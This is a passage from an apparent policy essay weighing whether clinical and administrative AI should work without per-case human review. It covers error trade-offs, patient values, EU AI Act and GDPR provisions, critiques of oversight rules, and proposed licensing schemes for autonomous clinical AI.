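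Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people on something they can't verify, and that human intervention may then be undesirable. Much of the hypothetical case fits that description. Their argument also counts against a sham check at least as strongly as it supports a real one, since nobody defers if the AI works alone. If a real check benefited only the reviewer's agency, patients could reasonably object to suffering 50 extra errors for it.

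### Decisions that depend on what a patient values

The most serious challenge to the fifth premise is that some decisions have no right answer, so an error rate can't be measured for them. Isaac Kohane, who leads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, gives an example in Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (2026). A woman with severe anorexia is vomiting, and her blood chemistry looks bad. She refuses to eat but says she will tomorrow. When Kohane's Human Values Project asked doctors around the world whether to insert a feeding tube against her will, they split evenly, as did AI models.

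American doctors gave more weight to the patient's autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe did, and the AI models gave it much less weight than the Americans did. Across dozens of cases, some models consistently favoured autonomy, others the patient's welfare and others justice. A test that used American doctors as its reference standard would therefore give some models a high error rate, while a test that used doctors elsewhere might give the same models a low one.

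*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) uses three questions from the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino to show where values enter clinical decisions. A clinician must ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help a great deal with the first two. The third also depends on the patient's values and circumstances, so Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that an accurate prediction is not enough to determine the right decision.

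Suppose one cancer treatment gives patients an average of 20 months to live but carries a 10 per cent risk of death in the first month, while another gives an average of 12 months with almost no early risk. A patient who wants to live as long as possible might choose the first, but one who most wants to attend a daughter's wedding in six weeks might choose the second. An AI that recommends the first treatment to both may give the second patient the wrong advice, even though it has the odds right.

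Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude that clinicians must keep authority over AI in such decisions, though they also say that refusing without justification to use a tool that reduces errors would be a professional failure. But the fact that a decision depends on values isn't enough to show that clinicians should have authority over it. The values that matter are the patient's, and a patient who understands the options can choose without a doctor approving the AI's advice. Software can also ask patients about things that matter to them, such as weddings. If it gives them more time to answer than a hurried doctor does, it may serve their autonomy better.

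The example does rule out leaving the choice to whatever preferences the system happens to have. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues point out that developers build value assumptions into training data, outcome measures and thresholds long before a patient arrives, and that asking patients for feedback afterwards can't correct those assumptions. They want patients to have a say while developers are still designing the tool.

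The feeding-tube case is harder because the illness may prevent the woman from making a competent decision. Someone else must then decide, and if doctors are evenly split, her treatment would depend on who was on duty. A hospital that adopted one model would treat all such patients alike. That is fairer in one respect, but it would also apply one contested view to all of them, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. A public rule, with an ethics committee or court for disputed cases, would deal with both problems. This would also be human control, but of a different kind from a doctor checking the model's diagnosis.

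### Doormen and doctors

Physicians also do work that no diagnostic test measures. Wachter illustrates this with what he calls the doorman fallacy. As TecnoAndroid recounts it, people expected automatic doors to eliminate doormen, but luxury buildings still employ them because doormen also accept parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. The fallacy is to define the job as opening doors and conclude that a motor can do it. In Wachter's view, physicians similarly break bad news and help patients find the choice that suits them.

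Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply, that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, is fair but limited. If a doorman insisted on working the automatic door by hand and sometimes shut it on a resident, the fact that he also takes in parcels would be a poor reason to let him. But the building could keep him for his other work and let the door run automatically. Similarly, a hospital could let AI make a diagnosis and have a physician explain it, comfort the patient and discuss what to do. The analogy is therefore a good argument for keeping physicians but a weak one for having them review AI's diagnoses.

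Emanuel accepts much of this. In the interview with Southwick, he says he expects empathy and connection with patients to become more important and wants medical schools to change their training accordingly. He also concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. A hospital can't ignore that preference, since patients who distrust AI may stay away. But it is a reason to offer patients a choice rather than to impose less accurate care on everyone.

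Whether patients see a physician who uses AI or get care from AI alone may depend on money. In *A Giant Leap*, Wachter predicts that physicians with AI will provide the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues against this view. If AI alone makes fewer errors, poorer patients might get the more accurate diagnosis while richer ones pay for company and conversation. A health system that valued both accuracy and conversation would try to give poorer patients someone to talk to as well.

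### Unequal errors

A lower average error rate can hide a higher rate for some patients. Suppose 9,000 patients belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. The hybrid is wrong for 5 per cent of each group, so it makes 500 errors. AI alone is wrong for 3 per cent of the majority and 12 per cent of the minority, so it makes 390 errors. The total falls by 22 per cent, but errors in the minority rise from 50 to 120.

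In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, an article on European data protection law, Van Kolfschooten (2024) gives the example of skin cancer software that may perform worse for Black patients because its training data included too few of them. Patients can also be disadvantaged before diagnosis, for instance if heart monitoring requires a smartphone they don't own.

Human checking does not reliably correct this bias, since doctors can share it and may have learned from the same unrepresentative pictures. On the figures above, the hospital would make 320 errors if it used AI alone for the majority and kept the hybrid for the minority, fewer than under either arrangement. But it can do this only if it measures error rates for each group, because a reviewer looking at one case at a time will not discover such a pattern. Slower or costlier care for the minority would also be unfair,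 so the arrangement should last only until the software improves.

Errors can also be spread unevenly over time. When 500 doctors read scans, their mistakes fall on different days and different kinds of patients, but when 500 hospitals use one program, a bad update can make them all misread the same kind of scan on the same morning. A fault that causes 5,000 extra errors and has a one in 50 chance of happening each year adds only 100 errors a year to the average. A hospital comparing averages would therefore miss how much worse the bad year would be for patients. Trying each update at a few hospitals first, or keeping a second supplier, would limit the damage without a human check on every scan.

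### The right to contest a decision

People may also want a human to turn to when they think a machine has treated them wrongly. Review of contested decisions differs from routine review because the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed, and they often have information that the system lacked.

Letting people appeal to a human reviewer can also lower the error rate. Suppose that benefits software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and that the people affected appeal against 60 of the wrong decisions and 240 of the right ones. Of the appealed decisions, 20 per cent are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of all decisions. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches half of errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of right outputs, would correct 30 of the appealed decisions and introduce about five new errors. If the same reviewer checked every case, the number of errors would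 more than double.

Appeals protect only those who know that something is wrong. Someone refused a benefit usually knows about the refusal, but a patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared has no reason to complain. Appeals also favour people with time, confidence and education. They work better if the system gives reasons. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues accept that explanations remain useful for contesting decisions and establishing legal liability, even where patients could trust a tool without them.

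### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the European market are high-risk.

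The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for listed uses, which include decisions about benefits and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't plainly require someone to approve every output. A person who monitors many cases and can stop the system may therefore be enough for some uses, so the article is not a general ban on AI operating alone.

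The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, this is the only psychological bias that the act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named. The act does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in who is responsible, because the provider must make awareness possible but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where workload and management affect it. Enforcement will be difficult because proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing the right answer. They recommend that the technical standards for applying the act refer to current research on automation bias.

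The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bases human control on the rights of the person affected. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

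In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to rely on the word "solely" and escape the article by adding a person's signature. In the case, the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks made the final decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

Van Kolfschooten argues that the ruling could help patients but that their position is still weak. A patient can refuse an operation by an autonomous robot, but has no general right to the same treatment without AI, so refusing may mean going without care. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover decisions made with medical devices. She proposes interpreting Article 22 more broadly to protect patients' health privacy, which includes their autonomy and physical integrity.

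### When oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and objected that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. The rules then make a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt software they should have rejected. When it goes wrong, the blame falls on front-line employees instead of the officials who bought it or the company that sold it.

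Green doesn't conclude that the software should run alone. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the case before the agency went ahead. Robodebt would have been hard to justify under these requirements.

Green's criticism applies directly to products sold on the promise that a doctor reviews every output. If no one has measured how often the doctor catches errors and how often the doctor makes correct outputs wrong, the promise mainly reassures the buyer. A weak oversight rule can still be better than none, since it gives a conscientious employee some authority to object. But if legislators rely on that rule as the main protection, they leave the employee, who is least able to judge, with the hard question of whether the system is good enough to use.

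### Licensing AI like a doctor

If case-by-case review does little good, a government can control who may use a system, for what, and for how long. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and Ariel Stern proposed licensing AI as a practitioner. Congress was then considering the Healthy Technology Act, which would let AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off.

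Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel developed the idea of licensing clinical AI in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, April 2026). The paper covers AI that makes decisions about care "without per-case clinician review". According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, they consider the existing rules for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems." A few months later, two of them were on opposite sides of the doorman dispute, so people can accept the need for such a licence and still disagree about how much of medicine AI should take over.

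Bergman explains the stages in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI first takes the American medical licensing examinations and must score at least as high as the median recent human candidate. It then works in a clinic under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review its cases. If it does well, it receives a licence for a limited set of tasks in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two, and the AI would hand over any case that was serious or outside its scope.

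A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, would certify the systems. Hospitals would have to test a system on their own patients, monitor it, report harm and retire it when necessary. Bergman says the risk comes from how and where a clinic uses a model, so approving the model alone wouldn't be enough.

The licensing scheme addresses several concerns about responsibility. Officials would have to justify a licence, the hospital would answer for how the system is used, and either could withdraw it. The scheme deals less well with contested values, because a licensing examination can't show whether a model's approach to patient autonomy suits the people it will treat. The examinations are also the weakest stage, because strong models pass them easily and because they were designed for people, who can be assumed to have other abilities that AI may lack. The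 supervised period is much more informative, provided that the reviewers don't simply defer to the model.

The rules for changing a licence matter as much as the rules for granting one. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would create a board of technologists and clinicians to govern autonomous clinical AI. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what the AI may do or limits entry to the market. This would protect new systems from doctors who want to keep out competitors, but it would also make it harder to restrict a system after evidence of harm.

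In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot of a narrower version, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections. Under the announced terms, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect, and the software can then issue renewals in that class by itself. In mid-2026 Penn LDI still counted Utah among the states whose laws let AI prescribe some drugs. At that time, Penn LDI researchers called for a single federal standard to replace separate state rules.

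Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and patients can come to harm if they run out. But by the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error show only that the error rate in that class is below about 1.2 per cent, which could still mean up to 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. The reviewers also see the software's decision before they judge it, so some of their agreement may be deference. Better tests would be to have physicians decide a sample of renewals without seeing the software's answer, and to check later whether patients came to harm.
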